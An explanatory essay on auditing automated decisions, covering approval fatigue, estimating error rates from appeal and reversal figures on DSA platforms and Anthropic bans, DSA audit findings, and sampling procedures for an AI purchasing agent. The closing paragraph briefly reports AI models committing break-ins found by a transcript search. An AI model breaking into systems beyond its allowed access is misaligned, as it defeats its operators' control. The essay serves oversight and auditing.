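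Waiting is sometimes riskier than acting. If an agent suspects that a payment about to leave the account is fraudulent, an hour's delay could lose the money. The agent can instead take a milder, easily reversed step, such as freezing the payment for an hour, and ask a person before cancelling it.

### The cost of asking too often

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Every request adds to this approval fatigue, so the same person judges other requests less carefully.

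Suppose a purchasing agent proposes 200 actions a day. Ten are like the supplier's cancellation, with 4,000 euros at stake in each, and 190 are like the cartridges, with 8 euros at stake in each. If each action has a 2% chance of being a mistake, the expected loss is 800 euros a day from the large actions and about 30 euros from the small ones. Assume that a buyer who gets ten requests a day catches 80% of the mistakes, and that a buyer who gets 200 catches 20%.

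| | Ask about the 10 large actions | Ask about all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes caught | 80% | 20% |
| Loss avoided each day | 640 euros | 166 euros |
| Cost of the buyer's time, at one minute each | 7.50 euros | 150 euros |

Asking about everything costs 20 times as much and avoids about a quarter of the loss. The 80% and 20% are invented, and a real buyer may stay more attentive. But asking about the 190 small actions could never avoid more than 30 euros of loss, so it is a bad idea even if the buyer never tires. Fatigue makes it much worse, because the buyer also starts to miss the large mistakes.

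The operator can measure both percentages for its own staff by adding known mistakes to the approval queue, as it would to test its complaint reviewers. If the share that staff catch falls during the afternoon or after a certain number of requests, they have reached their limit. The operator can then raise the value above which the agent asks for approval, or spread the requests over more people. A company that relies on approvals without testing them may have no protection, even though its log is full of approvals.

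### Restoring and paying for the cancelled order

The longer the mistake with order 7731 goes unnoticed, the less the company can restore. In this invented example, the last ordinary delivery truck that would have arrived in time was loaded at 14:00 on 8 June. For a few hours afterwards, the company could still have sent a refrigerated van for 300 euros.

| When someone finds the mistake | What the company can restore | What it must pay |
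|---|---|---|
| During a hold, before 09:12 | Nothing has changed | Nothing |
| 11:00 on 8 June | The order and the scheduled payment; the goods leave on the truck | Nothing |
| 15:12 on 8 June, when the supplier learns of it | The order and the payment, with a special delivery | 300 euros for the van |
| 26 June, when the outside reviewer rules | The supplier's record as a reliable seller | The supplier's loss |

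The disputes desk could have solved the problem for 300 euros on the afternoon of 8 June if someone there had checked the date and had the authority to order a van. It rejected the complaint, so the last row applies.

By 26 June the company has no reason to reinstate the order, since the goods no longer exist, but it still needs to correct its own files. The agent recorded that the order would arrive too late, and it may use that entry when it next chooses between suppliers. The entry should be changed to show that the company made the mistake, and the company should send the correction to anyone with whom it shared the supplier's delivery record.

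The company should make up the rest in money, putting the supplier where it would have been if the order had gone ahead. The supplier lost the price of 4,000 euros and paid 120 euros to dispose of the spoiled goods, but it saved 180 euros on delivery. It offered the goods to two other customers on 9 June and neither wanted them, so there is no resale income to deduct. The company owes 3,940 euros.

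The company should send this money as a new payment with the reference PA-000417, rather than reinstating the 4,000-euro payment that the agent withdrew, so that both companies' accounts show what the money was for. Depending on its contract with the firm that built the agent, the company may be able to recover some of the money from that firm, but the supplier shouldn't have to wait while they argue.

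## Estimating from appeals how many decisions are wrong

The company has corrected one cancellation by paying the supplier 3,940 euros. Its agent may have made the same mistake with suppliers who never complained, and the company's complaint figures are the easiest way to estimate how many. Platforms publish such figures for tens of millions of complaints. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that someone challenges, and the reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes. Together they narrow the range of possible values for the error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, though neither measures it directly.

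### How often platforms reverse themselves

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard found a higher rate, 39.1%, for the second half of 2025 alone. Very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decision in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcome they disclosed.

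| Service | Complaints (millions) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.51 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.26 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.43 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.41 | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.31 | 36% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.01 | 9.6% |

The 39.1% excludes another 17.8 million complaints that Google Search reported without outcomes. The overall reversal rate would be 28% if Google Search upheld all the decisions in those complaints and 56% if it reversed them all.

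Reversal rates for closed accounts can be much lower. Apple reversed its decision in 8 of 370 account appeals, or 2%, according to *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the account bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026.

A SHEIN seller was almost ten times as likely to win an appeal as a YouTube user, but SHEIN's moderation is not necessarily ten times worse. A marketplace may remove a toy because the listing lacks a safety certificate. When the seller uploads the certificate, the marketplace restores the listing and counts a reversal, even though the removal was correct given what it knew then. Maynard thinks marketplaces restore many contested listings after reviewing them again, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

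YouTube's rate also looks five times better than TikTok's, yet the gap nearly disappears if we compare reversals with all the actions each platform took. TikTok's 7.1 million reversals equal 2.8% of the own-initiative actions in its transparency report. YouTube's 670,000 equal 2.2% of its actions on users' content. YouTube received 23 complaints for every 100 of those actions and TikTok only 6. If the extra complaints were mostly weak, they lowered YouTube's reversal rate without making its decisions any better. (Some of them may have been about ads. Adding YouTube's actions on ads would bring its 2.2% down to 0.9%.)

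The reversal rate also depends on which complaints are counted. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers 161 appeals against the company's decisions on users' reports. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. If it had approved one of the two, its reversal rate would have been 50% for the appeals it considered, or 0.6% for all those it received.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

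On YouTube, the share of copyright disputes that uploaders win is probably much higher than the share of copyright claims that are wrong. YouTube's Content ID system compares each upload with files supplied by copyright holders and claims matching videos for them, nearly always automatically. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims that year, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.4% of the disputes. If 67.4% of all claims were wrong, Content ID would have made about 1.7 billion mistakes in a year. That is hard to believe, since most people who put a hit song in their video know that they did. They have little reason to dispute the claim, particularly as copyright holders usually take the advertising money and leave the video up.

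The number of appeals depends on what is at stake as well as on how many decisions are wrong. A removal takes the whole video offline, and uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright holders requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the share for Content ID claims. The type of case may matter too. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. TorrentFreak suggests that human involvement triggers more complaints. Another possible explanation is that copyright holders make claims by hand mainly when software can't settle the matter, and those claims would be more open to dispute whoever made them.

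A successful dispute also doesn't always mean that someone found a mistake. YouTube explained in its report on the second half of 2023 that the copyright holder who made the claim also reviews the dispute. If the copyright holder doesn't answer within 30 days, the claim lapses and YouTube counts a win for the uploader. The 67.4% therefore includes some disputes that the copyright holder didn't answer in time.

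If a copyright holder rejects a dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the copyright holder must then drop the claim or file a formal legal request to remove the video. In 2025 uploaders won 75% of these appeals, even though copyright holders had just confirmed the claims. In the second half of 2023, only 6% of uploaders who lost a dispute appealed, and some of the other 94% presumably had equally good cases.

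Reviewers also uphold decisions that are wrong. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes how the company Media Nov Records claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube took the video down and rejected both of Shokin's appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at the news site 404 Media. A table of appeals would still show YouTube's two rejections as correct decisions.

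One reason for such mistakes is a lack of time. Based on staff figures in Social Media Today, TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025. If they had all spent six hours of every working day on complaints, they would have had about 11 minutes for each one. They also had videos to moderate, so either the reviews were much shorter or software did many of them.

Sometimes a reviewer rejects a complaint without considering whether the person is right. When YouTube removes a video at a copyright holder's request, the uploader can file a counter notification, a legal request to put it back. In the second half of 2023, YouTube declined to forward 76% of these. Some gave an invalid reason, such as "I gave credit to the copyright owner", but others only lacked a required detail such as a postal address, so an uploader could be rejected despite owning the whole video.

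### From a reversal rate to an error rate

An estimate needs one more number, k, which is how many times likelier a wrongly treated person is to appeal than a rightly treated one. Suppose an operator makes N decisions, a share e of them wrong. If a rightly treated person appeals with probability a, a wrongly treated one appeals with probability ka. The operator then receives:

- N × e × ka appeals from people it treated wrongly
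- N × (1 − e) × a appeals from people it treated rightly.

Now assume that review is always correct, so that reviewers reverse every wrong decision they see and no others. The reversal rate r is then the first group's share of all appeals. N and a cancel, which leaves

r = ek / (ek + 1 − e)

Multiplying out gives r(1 − e) = ek(1 − r), and collecting the terms in e gives

**e = r / (r + k(1 − r))**

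If k is 1, people appeal wrong and correct decisions at the same rate, so the error rate equals the reversal rate, r. If k is higher, mistakes are more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions, so the error rate is lower than r. The formula is equivalent to dividing the odds of a reversal among appeals by k to get the odds of a mistake among all decisions.

k can be below 1, although we might expect it to be above 1 because appealing takes effort and a person with a good case has more to gain. A spammer who makes a living from an account will appeal every ban, while an honest user who has lost a free account may just open another.

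The operator's notices also affect k. A purchasing agent might be wrong in 3% of its cancellations. If the notices are vague, suppliers can hardly tell whether they have a case, so k might be 2 and the reversal rate would be 6%. If the operator starts quoting the date it relied on, wronged suppliers will see the mistake, and most of the others will see that the cancellation was correct. If k rises to 15, the reversal rate becomes 32%, though the agent is still wrong in 3% of its cancellations. A regulator that treated a high reversal rate as proof of bad decisions would penalize the operator for writing clear notices.

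### Anthropic's account bans

From January to June 2026, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so it reversed 10.6% of the appealed decisions. The table shows the formula's results for different values of k.

| k | Estimated error rate | Wrongly banned accounts | Share of them that appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 2.2 million | 2% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 1.2 million | 3.5% |
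| 3 | 3.8% | 430,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 133,000 | 32% |
| 32 | 0.37% | 42,000 | 100% |

The estimate can't fall below 0.37%, because the 42,000 overturned bans are already that share of the total. At that rate, every wrongly banned person has appealed, and k is at its maximum of 32. There is almost no upper limit. The appeals show only that 356,000 bans were right, so if every ban that nobody appealed was wrong, the error rate would be 97%. Nobody would believe that, but we can rule it out only from what we know about people, not from the figures.

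The last column is easier to judge than k. The 1.2% estimate is right only if about a third of wrongly banned people appealed. Customers who lost a paid account and months of work might well appeal at that rate, but it seems high for people who had opened a free account the week before. My guess at the actual rate would be no better than the reader's, but Anthropic could measure it.

Anthropic doesn't split its totals by the reason for the ban or by how it detected the account, so the overall error rate hides any differences between groups of accounts. Suppose ten million of the banned accounts were spam accounts opened in bulk, all rightly banned and none appealed. The 42,000 mistakes would then fall among the other 1.4 million, an error rate of at least 3%. That rate would matter much more to a customer who uses Claude for work than the overall rate of about 0.37%.

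The totals also don't show how many appeals were still pending at the end of June. If 100,000 were, Anthropic had decided 298,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a reversal rate of 14%. Some of the overturned bans may date from 2025, which would lower the minimum slightly.

Comparing two periods avoids some of the uncertainty about k. In the previous six months, Anthropic overturned 1,700 of 52,000 appealed bans, or 3.3%. If k was the same in both periods, it cancels out, and the odds that a ban was wrong rose by a factor of about 3.5. But the number of bans rose almost eightfold, so Anthropic was probably banning different kinds of account, whose owners may appeal for different reasons. Its reviewers may also have become more willing to overturn bans.

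### Allowing for mistakes in review

The formula can also drop the assumption that review is always correct. Let s be the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse when they see them, and f the share of correct decisions that they reverse by mistake. If a share q of the appealed decisions were wrong, then

r = qs + (1 − q)f, so q = (r − f) / (s − f)

and q takes the place of r in the formula for e.

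For Anthropic with k at 10, the estimate was 1.2%. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful bans they see, the estimate rises to 2.6%. If they recognise all of them but also reinstate 5% of the appellants who deserved their ban, it falls to 0.6%. In that case, about 18,700 of the 42,000 reinstatements would be mistakes, and the minimum would fall from 0.37% to 0.20%.

An operator can measure both s and f by mixing old complaints whose outcomes are known into its reviewers' work. Measuring k requires checking unchallenged decisions, for instance a random sample of them, because k depends on people who never complained.

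Tests with known material can also find mistakes that nobody appeals. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube to assess how accurately Content ID handled different types of copyrighted work. A suppliers' association could test a purchasing agent in a similar way by agreeing on a batch of test orders with the agent's operator.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

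Platforms also evaluate their own software, and the common report format includes three measures for this. Suppose a program checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. It removes 90 posts, 60 of which break the rules.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The program was right about the 60 posts and about the 9,870 harmless ones it left alone, so its accuracy is 99.3%.
- Precision is the share of removals that are right: 60 of 90, or 67%.
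- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the program removed: 60 of 100, or 60%.

Precision is the relevant measure for someone who wants to contest a removal, because 100% minus precision is the error rate e. Accuracy can be very misleading. Here, 99% of the posts are harmless, so a program that removed nothing would be 99% accurate.

The three measures together also reveal what mix of items a platform tested its software on. Wrong verdicts consist of missed violations and wrongful removals, and from this it follows that the share of tested items that broke the rules is

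(1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The table applies this to figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the reports on the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
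| Facebook | 100.00% | 96% | 52% | 0.01% at most |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

Facebook's accuracy figure is far higher than TikTok's, but the gap may reflect the items each platform used. If each platform calculated all three measures on a single set of items, hardly anything in Facebook's set broke the rules, while nearly everything in TikTok's did. A program that did nothing would have scored at least 99.99% on Facebook's set. TikTok's set can't have been a cross-section of uploads, because TikTok removed only about 0.5% of uploads worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The set probably consisted mostly of items that the software had already picked out.

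Snapchat's 145% is impossible, and rounding can't explain it, so the company's three figures don't describe the same set of decisions. They may be averages of separate results, since Snapchat reported these measures by country.

YouTube's recall figures mean that its software caught about three in every 2,000 violations in users' content and 99.96% of violations in ads. Both figures may be correct for whatever YouTube measured, but the first is no use for judging how well the software works.

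The meaning of "accuracy" has probably changed between reports. TikTok's *Our fifth transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2025) gave a "high accuracy rate of 99.2%" alongside its 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. Six months later, in the common format, TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%. The older figure was probably closer to what the new format calls precision, though it is possible that the software got worse.

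### Checking TikTok's 97.6% against its reversals

A precision of 97.6% means that 2.4% of the decisions were wrong. We can roughly check this against TikTok's reversals, because if the reviews are correct, the error rate is at least the number of reversals divided by the number of decisions. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or 7.12 million. TikTok's records give different counts of its total decisions, so the minimum error rate depends on which count we use.

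| Count of TikTok's decisions | Millions | Reversals as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative actions, transparency report | 258.7 | 2.8% |
| Own-initiative actions, Transparency Database | 169.2 | 4.2% |
| Items removed | 112 | 6.4% |

All three shares are above 2.4%, even though they exclude anyone who was wronged but did not complain. This does not necessarily mean that the 97.6% figure is false.

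But the two figures don't cover the same decisions. TikTok, quoted by Social Media Today, says that "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions" proved correct. Users can also complain about decisions that people made, or about reports that TikTok rejected. They have at least six months to complain, so some of the reversals concern decisions from the first half of the year. The 112 million removals include videos, livestreams, ads, product listings and comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content removals under DSA*. They don't include milder restrictions or closed accounts, which people can also appeal.

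With the largest count, the figures can barely be reconciled. TikTok's software handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. If the same share applies to all 258.7 million actions, software took 243 million of them, and an error rate of 2.4% gives 5.8 million mistakes. The remaining 1.3 million reversals could have come from the 16 million actions that involved people and from rejected reports. The figures fit only if every mistake by the software was appealed and reversed. If half were, 4.2 million reversals must have come from the other sources, equal to more than a quarter of the actions that involved people.

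So the two figures are in some tension, but that doesn't prove either is wrong. TikTok could also have reversed many correct decisions because users supplied new facts or reviewers were lenient. To settle this, TikTok would need to publish reversals of its automated decisions separately and match them to the period when it made those decisions.

Knowing who confirmed the 97.6%, and how, would also help. A platform can have people recheck a sample of its removals, or it can count every removal as correct unless an appeal succeeds. The second method would give TikTok about 97.2% using its largest count of actions, which is so close to 97.6% that a reader can't tell from the number alone which method a platform used. The method matters because 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 were automated.

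### Figures an operator should publish

An agent's operator can avoid most of these problems by publishing a few more counts, separately for each type of action. The middle column shows these counts for an invented company whose purchasing agent cancelled 20,000 orders in six months.

| Figure | Cancelled orders | Why others need it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 20,000 | To calculate the appeal rate |
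| Actions whose affected party received notice | 18,000 | Nobody else was likely to complain |
| Complaints received | 700 | To see how many never reached a decision |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 40 | To leave them out of the reversal rate |
| Still waiting | 60 | To leave them out for now |
| Upheld | 450 | To calculate the reversal rate |
| Changed: the agent was wrong on the facts it had | 90 | These are the agent's errors |
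| Changed: new information | 45 | The agent's decision may have been right at the time |
| Changed: goodwill or a missed deadline | 15 | These say little about the decision |

The company decided 600 complaints and changed its decision in 150, so its reversal rate is 25%. Only 90 of the changes corrected a mistake by the agent, so r is 90 out of 600, or 15%. The error rate among the 18,000 cancellations with notice is then 15% if k is 1 and 1.7% if k is 10. It can't be below 0.5%, because at least 90 of those cancellations were mistakes. The complaints can't be used to estimate the error rate for the 2,000 suppliers that received no notice.

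The misread date on order 7731 belongs with the 90, because the agent had an earlier confirmation showing how this supplier writes dates. If the supplier had phoned to say it could deliver a week earlier than the confirmation stated, the case would belong with the 45. The company has an interest in moving cases from the first group to the second, so the reviewer should record the reason when deciding the complaint, and the action record should show which facts the agent had.

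Complaints should count towards the period in which the agent acted. If a supplier complains in July about a cancellation in June, the complaint goes into the figures for the first half of the year. The company updates those figures six months later, when few complaints are still pending. Otherwise an agent that suddenly takes on more work will seem to improve, because its actions are counted before the complaints about them come in.

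Different types of action need separate rows. If the company added two million emails about delivery dates to the 20,000 cancellations, the same 90 mistakes would make up less than 0.005% of the agent's actions, instead of 0.5% of the cancellations with notice. Actions that a person approved beforehand should also have their own row, so that others can compare them with fully automated ones.

The company should publish the wording of its notices and the date of any change to them, since a clearer notice can by itself raise the reversal rate. It should also publish its reviewers' results on complaints with known outcomes, and its best estimate of k with the evidence behind it. If it advertises a precision figure for its agent, it should state how many actions it checked, how it chose them, and whether the checkers could see the agent's decisions.

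## Auditing agent actions by sampling and outside inspection

The company's complaint figures do not cover the 2,000 suppliers whose orders its agent cancelled without notice, or suppliers that received a notice, overlooked the mistake in it and sold their goods elsewhere. To count these errors, someone has to select and check cancellations that nobody challenged.

Auditors under the DSA have come across decisions that people had no chance to challenge. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviews the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. According to one report, Booking.com had sometimes rejected users' content without sending them a statement of reasons, so those users didn't know there was a decision to challenge. Booking.com found the failure itself, but an upcoming audit gives a company more reason to look for such failures.

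### What a DSA auditor does

Platforms choose and pay the auditors who carry out their yearly audits, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) forbids them to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, and grades each duty separately. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied but could do better. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative.

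Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) objects to the rule that a single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. In the year to May 2025, the accounting firm EY found that Google's five largest services met 331 of 352 duties (94%), yet all five received a negative overall opinion. One of Google Shopping's negative findings was for a policy without a short summary. Google has a point, because KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services, so the overall grade hardly distinguishes one service from another.

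EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) explains how the firm tested individual duties. It examined YouTube's internal checks for some duties and looked at cases directly for others. When there were more than 250 cases and the firm had other evidence, it sampled 25. Without other evidence, it raised the sample to about 60 or carried out further tests. If one case in 25 was wrong and the error looked random, it checked at least 15 more. An error rate above 5% counted as a failure.

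The sample of 60 suits the 5% threshold. If 5% of all cases are wrong, the chance that 60 random cases contain no errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the rate is lower. A clean sample of 25 is much weaker evidence, because it would occur 28% of the time at the same error rate. Neither sample size is useful for detecting an error rate of 1%, because even 60 cases would then be clean more often than not.

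A 5% threshold is also generous for a company of this size, since 5% of YouTube's reported actions on users' content in the second half of 2025 is about 1.5 million. EY used its samples to test whether YouTube followed a rule, such as filing a statement on time, so they don't measure how many of its removals were wrong.

### What the auditors found

Auditors found many faults in the platforms' records. Zornetta reports that YouTube filed 14% of its database entries later than its four-day limit. Zalando, an online fashion shop, filed some entries several weeks late, and its internal records listed filing numbers that did not exist in the database. When the auditor applied Zalando's method to the company's internal data, the results differed from the figures in its transparency report. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems behind its report, so its auditor could not reach a conclusion.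 X left out the error rates of its automated tools.

KPMG compared the grades in the first two rounds. It has an interest in the results because it also audits some of these platforms, but the reports are public and anyone can repeat the count.

| Duty | Negative grades, 2024 | Negative grades, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content the outcome and how to contest it | 15% | 43% |
| Give a statement of reasons | 26% | 5% |
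| Tell complainants the outcome and their further options | 15% | 24% |
| Report on moderation | 31% | 22% |
| File entries in the Transparency Database | 26% | 14% |
| Report on moderators and accuracy by language | 31% | 14% |

There are only about 20 reports a year, so each platform accounts for about five percentage points. The fall from 26% to 5% for statements of reasons therefore means about four fewer platforms failed.

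That 5% is hard to reconcile with Brandes's finding that 18 of 25 database entries didn't explain why the item fell under the rule. The notices sent to users may be better than the public entries, and Brandes included smaller platforms that have no audit duty. But auditors may also be checking that a statement exists and has the required parts, which stock wording can satisfy. KPMG notes that many statements left out the legal reference, whether automation was used, or the options for redress.

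The results on complaints are worse. Auditors found that platforms handled complaints late, told people the outcome late, or did not tell them what they could do next. In some cases the platform had restricted the disputed content or account data too early, which would also make it harder for a dispute body to review the case.

Auditors have missed discrepancies that outsiders found in public data. X passed the test on database filing in 2024, although its transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions and its database entries showed none. Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared the two records, and this failure may have continued. Google's response to its 2025 audit lists no outstanding recommendation on database filing, yet more than 99% of the actions on users' content that YouTube reported for the second half of that year were missing from the database. The audited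 period ended in May, so the gap may have arisen afterwards, but comparing the two totals would reveal a gap of that size.

### Auditors that the company chooses

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Critics worry that a firm hoping to keep a yearly contract will go easy on the client. They cite X, whose first auditor, FTI Consulting, found it in breach of nine duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing risks to society, and hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit.

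BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO gave no opinion on 10 of them, including the duty to tell people who report illegal content what X decided, because the European Commission was investigating X. For another 14, no cases had been reported, so BDO assessed only how X had designed its process. X passed the audit on the other 51. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, but only because of the 10 duties on which it gave no opinion.

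EY left similar gaps in its first-round audit of Facebook. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's duties to provide reasons, run a complaints system and file database entries. Two years later, Meta had to commit to improving its complaints system.

Auditors who skip duties under investigation explain that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in the DSA lets an auditor skip a duty for that reason, and Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. An auditor can simply report what it tested and found, and add that the regulator may know more. This is possible, since FTI gave conclusions on duties under investigation, although its report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024),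 also omits duties for which it had too little evidence.

Holznagel's other main criticism is that platforms set the standards for their own audits. Under the Commission's rules, auditors base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Facebook, for instance, defines timely handling of a complaint as 72 hours. EY says its professional standards don't allow it to develop its own criteria. If it finds a benchmark inadequate, it can fail the platform on that duty or decline to reach a conclusion, but it can't substitute a better benchmark.

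Defenders of the system can answer that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and that the DSA bans fees that depend on the audit's result. Paid auditors still gave most services a negative overall opinion. X was paying FTI when FTI criticised it, which suggests that payment matters less than the power to replace the auditor afterwards. Albert notes that some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors to protect independence. A change becomes a problem when the audited company decides when to make it and whom to hire next.

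The operator of an AI agent can pay for the audit while someone else chooses the auditor. The regulator, or the common fund that pays the dispute bodies, could appoint an auditor for three years and have the sole power to end the contract early. Whichever body appoints the auditor should also define what counts as an error, after consulting suppliers and other affected groups.

### A procedure for auditing an agent

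EY gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. An agent's auditor can't leave out the software, because the software makes the decisions. But the auditor can judge much of the agent's work by checking a random sample of actions against the documents, without understanding the model. For the purchasing agent's 20,000 cancellations, the procedure has six steps.

1. Define the population and the error before looking at any case. The population is every order the agent cancelled between January and June. A cancellation is an error if the facts available to the agent did not justify it, which is also how the company counted the 90 errors it found through complaints.
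2. Confirm the list against records that the company doesn't write. The auditor asks payment providers and a selection of suppliers for their own lists of cancelled orders, and adds any that the company's list lacks.
3. Sort the cancellations into risk groups and draw at random within each group. The company hands over the full list first and learns which cases the auditor has drawn only afterwards, so it can't tidy them up.
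4. Hide the agent's decision from the reviewers. They get the order, the messages and the purchasing rule as they stood just before the decision, and answer whether the company should have cancelled. The auditor has to mix in orders that the agent kept, since otherwise the reviewers would know that the agent cancelled every order in the pile.
5. Give some of the files to a second reviewer and measure how often the two disagree.
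6. Publish the error rate with its margin of error, the sample sizes and the definition.

Reviewing the kept orders can also reveal any that the company should have cancelled, which are agent mistakes that no supplier would complain about.

### How many actions to check

The usual formula for the sample size is

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²**

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 actions. If the rate turns out to be 2%, the same margin takes about 18,800.

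The number of actions has little effect on the number of checks needed unless the sample is a large part of the total. An operator with ten million actions needs about 9,500 checks, and so does one with a billion. The company has only 20,000 cancellations, so it needs fewer. The table assumes an error rate of 1% and 15 minutes for each check.

| Margin of error | Sample from a very large population | Sample from 20,000 | Hours for the 20,000 |
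|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 38,000 | 13,100 | 3,280 |
| 0.2 points | 9,500 | 6,400 | 1,610 |
| 0.5 points | 1,500 | 1,400 | 350 |

In a large population, halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. For most companies of this size, narrowing it from 0.5 to 0.2 points is probably not worth more than 1,200 hours.

Finding no errors in a sample of actions doesn't prove that there are none in the rest. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 actions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the audit can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the size of the clean sample gives approximately the same limit. If an operator's agents take a million actions a day, they could make 1,000 mistakes a day and still produce a clean sample of 3,000.

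### Auditing the 20,000 cancellations

Suppose the auditor checks 1,400 of 20,000 cancellations. It puts the 2,000 without notice in one group and splits the other 18,000 by whether the delivery date is ambiguous, as "09/06/2026" is. The results are invented.

| Risk group | Cancellations | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice sent, ambiguous date | 6,480 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 324 |
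| Notice sent, clear date | 11,520 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 58 |
| No notice | 2,000 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 80 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,400 | 48 | 2.3% | 462 |

The overall rate has to come from the last column. Dividing 48 by 1,400 gives 3.4%, which is too high because the auditor deliberately checked more of the risky cases. The margin of error, combining the three groups' margins weighted by size, is about 0.7 percentage points. The company should report that 2.3% of its cancellations were wrong, with a range of 1.6% to 3%, or roughly 320 to 600 orders. The rate for clear dates is the least reliable because it is based on only two errors. An exact calculation for that group alone gives a range of 0.1% to 1.8%.

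Complaints had uncovered 90 of these errors, so about 370 suppliers lost an order by mistake and never had the mistake corrected. The company can also calculate k, how many times likelier a wronged supplier was to complain than one whose order was correctly cancelled. Among suppliers that received notice, 2.1% of cancellations were wrong, compared with 15% of the cancellations that reviewers decided after a complaint. Dividing the odds, (0.15 / 0.85) by (0.021 / 0.979), gives a k of about 8. Given the audit's margin of error, k could be anywhere from 6 to 13, a much narrower range than the complaints alone could provide.

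Reviewers also make mistakes, and when an agent's error rate is low, their mistakes can outnumber the agent's. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 500 files and disagree on 29, or 5.8%. If they are equally careful and their mistakes are unrelated, each is wrong about 3% of the time. A single reviewer would then report an error rate of 5.2% when the true rate is 2.3%, mostly by marking good cancellations as bad. The auditor should therefore count a cancellation as wrong only if two reviewers independently judge it wrong, which brings the reported rate back to about 2.3%. The second reviewer should also receive some files that the first did not mark as wrong, so that receiving a file doesn't reveal the first reviewer's judgment.

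Two reviewers can also share a mistake. If both assume that every supplier writes the day before the month, they will agree and both misread an American supplier's dates. Testing reviewers on files with known answers will reveal shared mistakes that the disagreement rate misses.

The audit takes 675 hours, including the 700 kept orders mixed in and about 600 second reviews. At the rates used earlier for complaint reviewers, it costs about 31,000 euros, or 1.50 euros per cancellation.

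### Rare and severe errors

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious errors. Suppose one action in 50,000 sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger. At a million actions a day, this happens 20 times a day, but a random sample of 9,500 actions has only a 17% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 150,000 actions, which would take 28 reviewers a year.

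Looking where severe errors are likely makes more sense than sampling at random. The auditor can check every payment to a new bank account and every order above 50,000 euros. It can also use software to search all the records for warning signs, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models. A random sample of 9,500 transcripts would almost certainly have missed the break-ins.

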